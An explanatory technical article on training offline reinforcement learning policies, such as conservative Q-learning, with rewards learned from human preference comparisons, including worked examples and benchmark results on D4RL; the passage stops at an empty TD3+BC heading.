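# Training policies with preference-learned rewards and standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms such as conservative Q-learning

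## What is being combined, and why?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. In offline RL, the program learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without trying actions itself. Preference-based reward learning supplies the rewards when nobody has specified them. People compare pairs of recordings, and a model fitted to their answers assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour. Combining the two methods makes it possible to train a program from old recordings and a modest number of human judgements.

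### Learning from logged runs

A laboratory might have logs from a thousand runs of HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each time step, the logs record a state $s$ (17 numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion), an action $a$ (the torques at its joints) and the next state $s'$. This record is called a transition, and a sequence of consecutive transitions is a trajectory. Each transition normally also includes a reward $r$, which for HalfCheetah increases with the robot's forward speed. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the logs is called the behaviour policy.

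The aim is a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of rewards along a trajectory with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under a given policy, and the Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the robot first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. With the best possible Q-function in hand, acting well is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest Q-value. That function satisfies the equation

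$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Q-learning trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. For each logged transition, it moves the network's estimate of the left side towards the right side, called the target. This doesn't require the robot to move, so one could in principle run Q-learning on the logs alone. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give this as an example of a simple offline method in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, then explain why it tends to fail.

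The problem comes from the maximum. The next state $s'$ comes from the log, but the action $a'$ that maximises the Q-value there may not. It may be an out-of-distribution action, one that the dataset contains rarely or never in that state, so the network has to extrapolate its value. Suppose the logged action has a true value of 10, and twenty untried actions each have a true value of 8 but estimates that are off by up to 3 in either direction. At least one of those twenty estimates will quite likely be above 10. The maximum then selects the highest estimate, and this inflated value goes into the target for the previous state, and then into the target for the state before that. An online learner would try the action, find that its value is 8, and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it.

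This did more damage in practice than expected. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same stream of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first copy generated the data by acting in the simulator, while the second learned from it without acting. The second performed far worse in every trial. The algorithm also failed when trained offline on a million transitions from a trained expert, because it soon drifted towards non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah in which the policy's return rises and then collapses as offline training continues, and enlarging the dataset does not generally prevent the collapse.

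Offline RL algorithms, or solvers, are therefore pessimistic in some way. They either assign low but plausible values to anything the data do not support, or keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for instance, adds a training term that pushes down the Q-values of actions outside the data. All of these algorithms take the reward in each transition as given.

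### Rewards from comparisons

For HalfCheetah, a designer can write the reward as a formula based on speed. It is much less clear how to write a reward based on sensor readings for a robot that should scramble an egg, although most people could tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used that ability by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer.

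Each answer is a preference label: a judgement that one of two recorded trajectory segments is better, or that they are equal. A reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ then has to turn these labels into a number for each state and action. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a segment is the exponential of its summed reward $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$, the chance that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ becomes

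$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

If the reward model gives two HalfCheetah clips summed rewards of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4)$, or 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, since only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

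Fitting the model means adjusting $\hat r$ so that the predicted chances agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \left( y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first segment, 0 if they preferred the second, and one half for a tie. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a platform for collecting such labels on offline datasets, follows this convention for ties. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label favors the first clip and 1.31 if it favors the second, so training on a label that favors the second will shrink or reverse the gap between the sums. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the sums are equal.

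The model simplifies how people judge. Under it, the error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but a tired labeller can get even an obvious pair wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The sums also leave out the discount factor, which amounts to assuming that labellers do not care when in a clip something happens. Despite these simplifications, the formula and the loss have hardly changed, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still adopts both as the standard framework.

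### The two-stage pipeline

Christiano and colleagues trained online. Their policy kept producing new behaviour, people kept comparing clips of it, and the reward model kept changing. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, removed the simulator from both halves. Their method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), runs as follows:

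1. Take a dataset of trajectories with states, actions and next states but no rewards.
2. Cut the trajectories into short segments and form candidate pairs.
3. Show one pair to a person and store the preference label.
4. Refit the reward model to all labels so far, and return to step 3 until the labelling budget runs out.
5. Write the reward model's output into every transition of the dataset (relabelling).
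6. Run a solver on the relabelled dataset and keep the policy it produces.

In step 3, OPRL prioritises pairs on which several reward models disagree, while a simpler version draws pairs at random. Information flows only one way between the stages, since nothing in step 6 can change the reward model.

Shin and colleagues do not claim that the components are new. The combination is appealing because neither the comparisons nor the policy training requires trial runs on hardware or a faithful simulator, since both use behaviour that a robot has already carried out. This matters most where a half-trained policy could break something or hurt someone. The method can also work with few labels, because a reward model trained on a handful of comparisons can assign rewards to the whole dataset. In a small maze with a million recorded transitions, 15 comparisons produced a policy that performed nearly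 as well as one trained on the benchmark's own reward, which the experimenters hid from the preference-based learner and used for scoring. In a larger maze, 15 comparisons were too few.

The relabelled dataset has the same format as any other offline RL dataset, so any existing offline RL algorithm can train on it. Some algorithms may still handle an imperfect reward better than others.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting labels during training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, because people saw the odd behaviour and marked it down. The offline pipeline lacks this safeguard, since nobody sees the new policy's behaviour until training is over.

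### A behaviour that nobody recorded

In one demonstration, Shin and colleagues use a point-like robot that moves around an open area under applied forces. The dataset contains its trips between random start and goal positions on a five-by-three grid. One of the authors compared segments of these trips and preferred those that ran counter-clockwise. No segment in the data contains a complete orbit, but the learned policy circles the area counter-clockwise repeatedly.

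This works by stitching, which joins parts of different recorded trajectories into a path that no single trajectory followed. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, the Q-function can propagate the value of reaching C back through B to A. In the orbiting task, the reward model assigns high reward to each short stretch of counter-clockwise motion, and the offline RL algorithm joins these stretches into an orbit. A policy that only imitated the recorded data would move between random goals.

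The evidence for the orbit is suggestive but thin, because it consists of plots of the resulting paths, with no score. In a pilot study, six participants taught the same behaviour, and all reportedly succeeded. An experiment with a swinging pole on a cart gives firmer evidence. The data came from 1,000 random runs of 200 steps each, in which the pole stayed upright and in view for an average of 23 steps. A policy trained on this data with preferences for a balanced pole raised that average to 111 steps.

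### The D4RL benchmark

Most experiments on the pipeline use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets with a matching simulator for each task. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *D4RL* and chose simulation because evaluating a new policy from logs alone is unreliable and evaluating it on real machines is hard to standardise. The tasks include mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen arm, but the most common are three running or hopping robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The datasets for these robots differ in the skill of the behaviour policy and are named accordingly.

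| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | a partly trained policy, at about a third of expert performance | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training a policy up to the medium level | 101,000 |
| medium-expert | medium and expert data in equal parts | 2 million |
| expert | a fully trained policy | 1 million |

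The size of the expert set and the one-third figure come from *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025); Fu and colleagues list the other sizes. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026).

Results usually appear as normalised scores:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

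A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert 100. Scores above 100 occur because the expert need not be the best possible policy. All datasets for one robot share these two reference points (*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so a score from random data is comparable with one from expert data. In their main comparison, Shin and colleagues instead set 100 to the return that the same solver reaches with the true reward, so a policy that scores 95 can still be poor. They also found that on many D4RL datasets a constant reward does about as well as the true one, so a high score is not always evidence of a good reward model.

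### Where a bad policy can come from

When the pipeline produces a HalfCheetah that falls over, the cause may be the reward model or the value estimates. Errors in the reward model enter the training target, $r + \gamma \max Q(s',a')$, through $r$, while errors in the value estimates enter through $\max Q(s',a')$.

Reward error enters through $r$. The preference labels may be wrong or too few, or the reward model may have learned to reward a feature that was only correlated with the preferred clips, such as a raised head in the faster runs.

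Limited data give a distorted picture of the dynamics, the way actions lead to next states. If a stride makes the robot stumble one time in ten, but the log holds only two attempts and one ended in a stumble, the data imply a risk of one half. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset, with values stored in a table instead of a network, converges to the optimal values for the dynamics implied by the recorded counts, which may differ from the real dynamics. A perfect reward would not correct this error, nor would it make up for missing coverage, where the dataset lacks the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

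The solver adds its own approximation error through $Q$. The $Q$ network extrapolates to actions missing from its training data, and the pessimism meant to limit the resulting error can keep the policy from choosing better actions. Fujimoto and colleagues also point out that training weights each transition by how common it is in the dataset, so the fit may be worst in the situations the new policy encounters most.

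Experimenters can measure the effect of using a learned reward by running the same algorithm on the same dataset twice, once with the true reward and once with the learned one. The difference in true return is due to the reward, but it applies only to that algorithm and dataset, since an algorithm that stays close to the logged data is less affected by errors in the reward. The learned reward can even produce the better policy, as Shin and colleagues found on one of the kitchen tasks, averaging over three training runs. They suggest that the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

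## How is a reward learned from preferences written into an offline dataset?

A preference label covers a whole segment, but an offline reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every transition. Converting labels to rewards is mostly routine, although the labels leave some properties of the reward undetermined. Whoever builds the pipeline sets those properties, often unintentionally, by choosing an output function or a rescaling rule. For a robot that can fall over, that choice may determine whether the trained policy walks.

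### From segments to transitions

Segments usually last a few seconds. Yuan and colleagues used 200 steps, or four seconds of video, for the running and hopping robots, and 50 steps, a little over three seconds, for a simulated robot hand. They collected 2,000 labelled pairs for each task, including five Atari games. Other studies have used far fewer pairs. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses labels for Hopper and Walker2d from an earlier collection with 100-step segments and only 100 or 500 pairs per dataset.

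A longer segment shows the labeller more of what an action leads to, but a single answer then covers more steps. Comparing two 200-step segments gives one label (left, right or equal) for 400 transitions.

The simplest reward model is a per-step network that takes only the current state and action as input. Yuan and colleagues use one with three layers of 256 units and a final tanh that keeps its output between −1 and 1. They train an ensemble of three networks to make the reward more stable, and OPRL also needs an ensemble to choose its pairs. For Atari, where inputs are images, they switch to a convolutional network and drop the tanh because it made training unstable.

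Relabelling then fills in only the reward field. The other fields of each transition, including the end-of-episode marker, keep their recorded values.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose a reward model fits the labels well, and someone adds a constant $c$ to its output at every step. Each segment has $H$ steps, so both sums grow by $Hc$, and the difference between them does not change:

$$\left(\hat R(\sigma^1) + Hc\right) - \left(\hat R(\sigma^2) + Hc\right) = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2).$$

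Adding a constant $c$ to the learned reward at every step does not change the predicted preference probabilities or the loss when the compared segments have equal length. Collecting more of these comparisons would not help determine the constant, even with perfect labellers. Comparing segments of different lengths $H_1$ and $H_2$ would help, because the constant would change the difference between their total rewards by $(H_1 - H_2)c$, but the usual datasets pair segments of equal length. In practice, the constant comes from the network's random starting weights and its output function.

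The scale of the reward is less clear. If people preferred one clip to another 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two sums would be 1, which would fix the scale. But most pairs get a single label, and if the labels largely agree with some consistent ranking, a larger gap always fits better. The loss for a correct prediction is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Training therefore keeps increasing the scale, more and more slowly, until it stops or the output function limits the reward. The final scale depends heavily on how long the network was trained.

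Long segments also make the reward differences between single steps small. If two segments' total rewards differ by 5, the model already gives the observed label a probability of 99.3%, yet over 200 steps that gap averages only 0.025 per step. This may help explain why Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that their reward models gave different state-action pairs nearly the same reward. They argue that such small differences make policy learning inefficient. Normalising the rewards widens the differences, but it also adds uncertainty, which makes value estimates less accurate and results more variable. As a compromise, they normalise the output of each network in an ensemble separately before averaging.

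Rescaling can also change the constant added to every reward. For example, if three transitions have learned rewards of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, stretching the range to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Both methods rank all equal-length segments in the same order as the original rewards, and both magnify errors (in the first, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.25). But only the second makes below-average rewards negative.

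In principle, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does affect a solver that balances the reward against a fixed penalty. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if every episode has the same length. HalfCheetah episodes run for a fixed time whatever the policy does, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return.

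### Episodes that can end early

Hopper and Walker2d are different, because their episodes end when the robot falls. The dataset marks the last transition of such an episode with $d = 1$ and all others with $d = 0$, and the target for the Q-function becomes

$$r + \gamma\,(1-d)\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

After a fall, the future is worth exactly zero. Whether zero is a bad outcome or an attractive one depends on the other rewards, and so on the constant that the comparisons left open. (An episode that merely reaches its time limit should keep $d = 0$, since the robot could have carried on.)

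With a discount factor of 0.99, adding a constant reward of 1 at every step raises the return by about 63 over 100 steps and about 100 over 1,000. The constant alone can therefore favour policies that stay alive longer. Suppose a steady gait lasts 1,000 steps and a reckless one ends in a fall after 100. Labellers preferred the reckless clips, and the reward model gives that gait 0.5 per step and the steady one 0. A third policy earns 0 per step and falls after 10. The returns of the three policies depend on the constant as follows.

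| Constant added to each step | Steady gait, 1,000 steps | Reckless gait, 100 steps | Early fall, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 95 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| −1 | −100 | −32 | −10 |

All three rewards fit the labels equally well, but each row has a different winner. The steady gait wins only if the constant is above about 0.87.

Gao and colleagues saw a problem similar to the one in the bottom row. When they left the output of their per-step network unrestricted, policies became much worse on some of the MuJoCo tasks. They suspect that negative rewards led the policy towards dangerous out-of-distribution actions that end the episode. For Hopper and Walker2d, they therefore ended the network with a ReLU function, which replaces negative outputs with zero. They did not do this for tasks without early endings. They did not test the suspected cause separately, but the arithmetic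 makes it plausible.

They also admit that the ReLU builds in an assumption that may not hold for the true reward. The assumption suits these two robots because their true reward includes a bonus for staying upright. In a task where the episode ends on success, the same function would reward the robot for delaying success.

Careful labelling doesn't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues instructed their workers to mark down a Walker2d robot that was about to fall, even if it had travelled farther than the one it was compared with. Such labels lower the reward of a tilting posture relative to an upright one, but they don't determine whether the tilting posture earns more or less than zero, which is what the robot gets once it has fallen.

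### Dividing one label among many steps

Under the summed-reward model, a label that favours segment $\sigma^1$ acts on each of its steps in the same way. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward of any one step in that segment is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r_t} = -\left(1 - P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)\right).$$

If the model gives the preferred clip a 73% chance of being chosen, training pushes up the predicted reward of every step in that clip with a strength of 0.27, and pushes down every step in the other clip equally. A stumble in the preferred clip therefore gets as much credit as the strides around it. The network can learn to score stumbles lower than strides only if stumbles appear more often in losing clips elsewhere in the dataset. Working out which steps deserve credit for an outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

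Gao and colleagues use a small gamble to show how a learned reward can credit the wrong step. From the starting state, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state and is better on average. The preference data contain four comparisons, all correct: good beats neutral twice, good beats bad once, and neutral beats bad once. A network that assigns a reward to each step tends to credit both the good state and the risky action preceding it when fitted to these labels. Over 500 random seeds, the network gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one in almost half of the runs. It predicted every label correctly in all 500, so label accuracy does not show that the network credited the right steps.

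The result has two caveats. First, the example also depends on an unrepresentative sample of comparisons, because the risky action ends well in three of its five appearances in the labelled pairs but only one time in ten in reality. Second, a solver adds up future rewards, so if the bad state has a low enough reward, the policy will avoid the risky action even though the action itself looks attractive. Gao and colleagues concede this possibility.

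### Rewards that depend on the past or the future

Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes both the reward and the way it adds up. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence and learns how much each element should draw on the others. In place of a plain sum, the strength of a segment is

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on all states and actions in the segment up to step $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the entire segment. If a robot hand drops the hammer at step 30, the model can put most of the weight there and little on the other steps. In the version of Yuan and colleagues, the weight of a step is the average attention it receives from all steps in the segment. The weights therefore add up to 1, which makes the strength an average of the rewards. A constant added to every $\hat r_t$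 still cancels, and now it would cancel even between segments of different lengths.

To label a transition, Yuan and colleagues give the reward model the stretch of trajectory leading up to it and use the last reward it outputs. By their description, the importance weights affect training but are not used in the label. The reward may depend on what happened fifty steps earlier, but the Q-function of a standard solver takes only the current state and action, so it has to average over the histories that lead there. Yuan and colleagues tested the design with CQL and two other solvers: implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates actions outside the data, and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to an online algorithm.

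Hindsight Preference Learning, the method of Gao and colleagues, looks forward instead. Its reward depends on the state, the action and what happened over the next few steps, five by default. The steps of the method are these:

1. On the full unlabelled dataset, train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the next few steps into a short code $z$. A second part of it learns which codes are likely after a given state and action.
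2. On the labelled pairs, fit a reward $\hat r(s,a\,|\,z)$ with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, taking $z$ from what really followed in the segment.
3. For each transition in the dataset, draw 20 likely codes and write in the average reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \hat r(s,a\,|\,z_i).$$

Suppose the risky action in the gamble has a conditional reward of 1 when the good state follows and −1 when the bad state follows. Averaging with the frequencies in the labelled pairs gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than a neutral 0. Averaging with the true frequencies, which the method can estimate from the much larger unlabelled dataset, gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. In the experiment, the method consistently ranked the safe action higher. However, it averages over futures that the behaviour policy produced, so a good action may get a low reward if that policy usually acted badly afterwards.

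Gao and colleagues report most of their results with IQL and repeat the comparison with AWAC, a solver that imitates the dataset's better actions more strongly. On four Hopper and Walker2d datasets with human labels, the average normalised scores with IQL are 77.7 for the per-step network, 80.6 for Preference Transformer and 90.0 for the hindsight method, compared with 99.7 for the true reward. The hindsight method also did best on most tasks in which the labelled pairs and the unlabelled data came from different behaviour policies, where its use of unlabelled data should help. Having the method look more than five steps ahead generally improved the policy up to a point, after which results fluctuated and declined, perhaps because a longer future is harder to compress accurately.

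The largest gain is on a task where a robot hand learns from a small set of human demonstrations to turn a pen. The hindsight method scores 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the per-step network and 11.2 for Preference Transformer. These baselines look weak, because *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 57.2 on the same dataset with a per-step network and the same solver, though with different human labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, imitating only the preferred segments scored 36.4, also well above their own per-step baseline. Part of the gap is probably due to the labels or the settings.

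### A diffusion model as the reward

Pang and colleagues give up the comparison of sums altogether. They use a diffusion model, which learns to predict the random noise that someone has added to an example. If $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a state-action pair and $\epsilon_\phi$ is the network's prediction, they define

$$D(s,a) = \exp\left(-\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\phi \rVert^2\right),$$

which is close to 1 when the prediction is accurate. Training pushes $D$ up for every transition in a preferred segment and down for every transition in a rejected one. In effect, each transition inherits the label of its segment.

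This has a weakness, because the losing clip in a pair of good runs may be better than the winning clip in a pair of bad ones. A second version, conditional DPR, therefore gives the network an extra input that stands for "preferred" or "rejected" and computes $D$ for each. It then replaces $D$ with the "preferred" value divided by the sum of the two. Neither version solves credit assignment in the sense of finding the decisive step. A stumble in a winning clip still counts as an example of good behaviour until enough stumbles in losing clips outweigh it.

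The reward for relabelling is the average of $-\log(1-D)$ over ten noise levels. Pang and colleagues tested this reward with three solvers, using the human labels of Yuan and colleagues. The table shows normalised scores, averaged over nine datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

| Solver | Per-step network | Transformer | DPR | Conditional DPR | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
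| IQL | 72.7 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| TD3+BC | 45.9 | 51.8 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 76.5 |

Some of the differences behind these averages are very large. On the medium-replay data for Hopper, CQL scored about 2 with rewards from either the per-step network or the transformer, but 90 and 83 with the two diffusion rewards. On the robot-hand tasks, conditional DPR raised IQL's average from about 20 to 29, but CQL and TD3+BC averaged below 5 with every reward model.

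Pang and colleagues say they do not know why the diffusion reward does so much better than the Bradley–Terry model. One possible explanation is that the diffusion reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, because $D$ lies between 0 and 1. A transition that the conditional version cannot classify has $D = 0.5$ and gets a reward of about 0.69, so 100 such steps add up to about 44 after discounting. The tanh networks of Yuan and colleagues can output negative rewards. The diffusion reward therefore includes a bonus for staying upright, and the collapse on Hopper is the kind of failure that such a bonus would prevent.

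HalfCheetah offers a rough check because a constant bonus in the reward cannot matter there. With CQL, the average score over its three datasets rose from 48.3 with the per-step network to 60.9 with conditional DPR, close to the 62.6 with the true reward. So the bonus cannot explain all of the improvement, although most of this gain comes from the medium-expert dataset. The table lacks the natural comparison, a per-step network with non-negative output run with the same solvers on the same labels.

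### Do transformers beat simple networks?

Studies disagree on how much a transformer reward model improves on a per-step network. In Kim and colleagues' original results, as quoted by Gao and colleagues, the transformer scored 84.5 on the Hopper medium-replay data and the per-step network scored 11.6. When Gao and colleagues reimplemented both designs with a ReLU output, the scores were 77.4 and 64.3. Across their four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the transformer did better on two and worse on two. The per-step network's gain of more than 50 points on Hopper medium-replay supports their remark that choices such as reward normalisation can affect performance considerably.

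Yuan and colleagues found that the transformer was more stable and performed better on average, particularly where the true reward is sparse. They suggest that it captures key events in a way closer to human judgement. When Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same labels, the transformer scored about five points higher with CQL and six higher with TD3+BC, but one point lower with IQL.

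Gaps of this size are hard to interpret, because repeating an experiment can change the result by far more. With a transformer reward and TD3+BC on the medium data for Hopper, Yuan and colleagues report a score of 99.4 and Pang and colleagues 22.4. With IQL on the medium-replay data, Yuan and colleagues report 22.7 and Pang and colleagues 88.8. Yuan and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, and Pang and colleagues over five.

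## What does each standard solver do with the reward it is given?

Every solver receives the same relabelled dataset but uses the rewards differently. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trades off reward against a penalty on rarely recorded actions, and TD3+BC trades it off against imitation of the recorded actions. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) use the rewards to set how strongly the policy imitates each recorded action. Decision Transformer labels each step with the sum of the rewards over the rest of the recording.

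These differences matter because preference labels don't determine the reward's additive constant and only weakly determine its scale. For example, doubling every reward can change which action CQL selects, but in TD3+BC the doubling cancels out of the policy's training objective.

### The two terms of conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the usual loss for a Q-function. This is the Bellman error, the squared gap between a Q-value and its target, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

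$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

The reward enters here and nowhere else. The next action $a'$ comes from the policy in training and may be out-of-distribution. To counter the overestimation that results, CQL adds a second term to the loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\,Q(s,a)\Big).$$

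The first average is over actions drawn from a comparison distribution $\mu$, which gives more weight to actions that the current policy would choose. Minimising the loss lowers their Q-values. The second average is over the recorded actions and is subtracted, so training raises their Q-values. The two effects cancel for any action that is as probable under $\mu$ as under the behaviour policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ weights the whole term relative to the Bellman error.

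In the version that Kumar and colleagues use most, $\mu$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the penalty falls more heavily on actions with higher Q-values. Adding the penalty to a standard online algorithm takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

### One state, two actions

A problem with a single state and no future shows how the two terms trade off. Let $b(a)$ be the frequency of action $a$ in the data, and hold $\mu$ fixed. The target is then just the reward, and the loss is

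$$\alpha\sum_a \big(\mu(a) - b(a)\big)\,Q(a) + \frac12\sum_a b(a)\,\big(Q(a) - r(a)\big)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ to zero gives $\alpha(\mu(a) - b(a)) + b(a)(Q(a) - r(a)) = 0$, and therefore

$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{b(a)} - 1\right).$$

CQL lowers the reward of each action by an amount that depends on how rare the action is, not on the reward.

Suppose action A makes up 90% of the data and action B 10%, $\mu$ chooses each action half the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The true rewards are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, but the reward model assigns B a reward of 0.8.

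| Action | Frequency | Amount subtracted | Q, true rewards | Q, learned rewards | Q, learned rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The learned rewards rank B first, but CQL still ranks A first because its penalty offsets the reward model's error. Doubling both rewards changes neither their order nor the penalties, yet CQL then ranks B first. The penalty subtracts about 0.44 more from B than from A, so CQL ranks B first once B's learned reward exceeds A's by more than 0.44, which happens when the rewards are scaled up by about half.

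The handicap grows sharply as the action becomes rarer. If B made up 30% of the data, its handicap would be 0.10, and CQL would choose it at the original scale. At 1%, the handicap would be about 5.

This protection does not depend on whether the reward is correct. If B had truly been worth 0.8, CQL would have rejected the better action for the same reason. If the reward model had overrated A, the penalty would have slightly increased the error.

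Letting $\mu$ depend on the Q-values, as in the practical version, barely changes the result. The values become 0.54 and 0.43 with the learned rewards, and 1.05 and 1.17 after doubling. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't affect the choice in either version, because it shifts both Q-values equally.

If an action never occurs in the data, no Bellman error term counteracts the penalty on its value, so in a table of values the penalty would lower that value without limit. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their derivation by assuming that every action has a positive frequency. A neural network limits the fall because the unseen action shares weights with similar recorded actions.

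Choosing $\alpha$ is also more complicated than in the example. Kumar and colleagues fix it for Atari games, but for continuous control they adjust it during training with a Lagrangian method. This method raises $\alpha$ while the penalised gap exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold is in the units of $Q$, so rescaling the reward changes how strict it is.

### Longer tasks and the lower bound

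Over many steps, the penalties add up along with the rewards. Kumar and colleagues prove that, without approximation error, the best policy under CQL's values maximises its return in the recorded dynamics minus a discounted sum of penalties. Since reward and penalty accumulate in the same way, each step in effect earns

$$r(s,a) - \alpha D(s), \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

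The quantity $D(s)$ is zero when the policy matches the behaviour policy and grows as they diverge. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a policy that chooses A and B equally often, it is 1.78, which gives a penalty of 0.18 per step at $\alpha = 0.1$. Reward models trained on long segments may separate two gaits by only about 0.025 per step. With differences that small, the penalty for moving far from the data would exceed the gain in reward.

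In the same formula, a constant reward gives every policy the same return if all episodes have the same length. Only the penalty then differs between policies, and it is lowest when the policy copies the behaviour policy.

CQL's best-known theorem is that its estimate of a policy's value is a lower bound on the true value when $\mu$ equals that policy. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimates for individual actions can still be too high. In the table, for example, A has an estimated value of 0.54 but a reward of 0.5.

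The theorem makes two assumptions about the reward. The first is that its size never exceeds some maximum $R_{\max}$. This maximum also sets the $\alpha$ that the proof requires:

$$\alpha > \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\max_s \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}\,D(s)}.$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times state $s$ occurs in the data, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. Doubling $R_{\max}$ doubles the required $\alpha$. This agrees with the example, where doubling $\alpha$ along with the rewards would have kept A ranked first.

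The second assumption is that the rewards in the dataset are the true rewards. After relabelling, CQL gives a lower bound on the return under the learned reward, and that return can be far from the true return. In the example, a policy that chooses A and B equally often has an estimated value of 0.47, which is below its value under the learned reward (0.65) but above its true value (0.40).

Collecting more transitions does not close this gap. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as $N(s)$ grows because it only has to cover sampling error, which averages out, but a reward model that overrates B does so in every transition that contains B. Kumar and colleagues also prove that CQL's policy is, with high probability, at least nearly as good as the behaviour policy, but that guarantee also depends on the dataset's rewards.

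### TD3+BC

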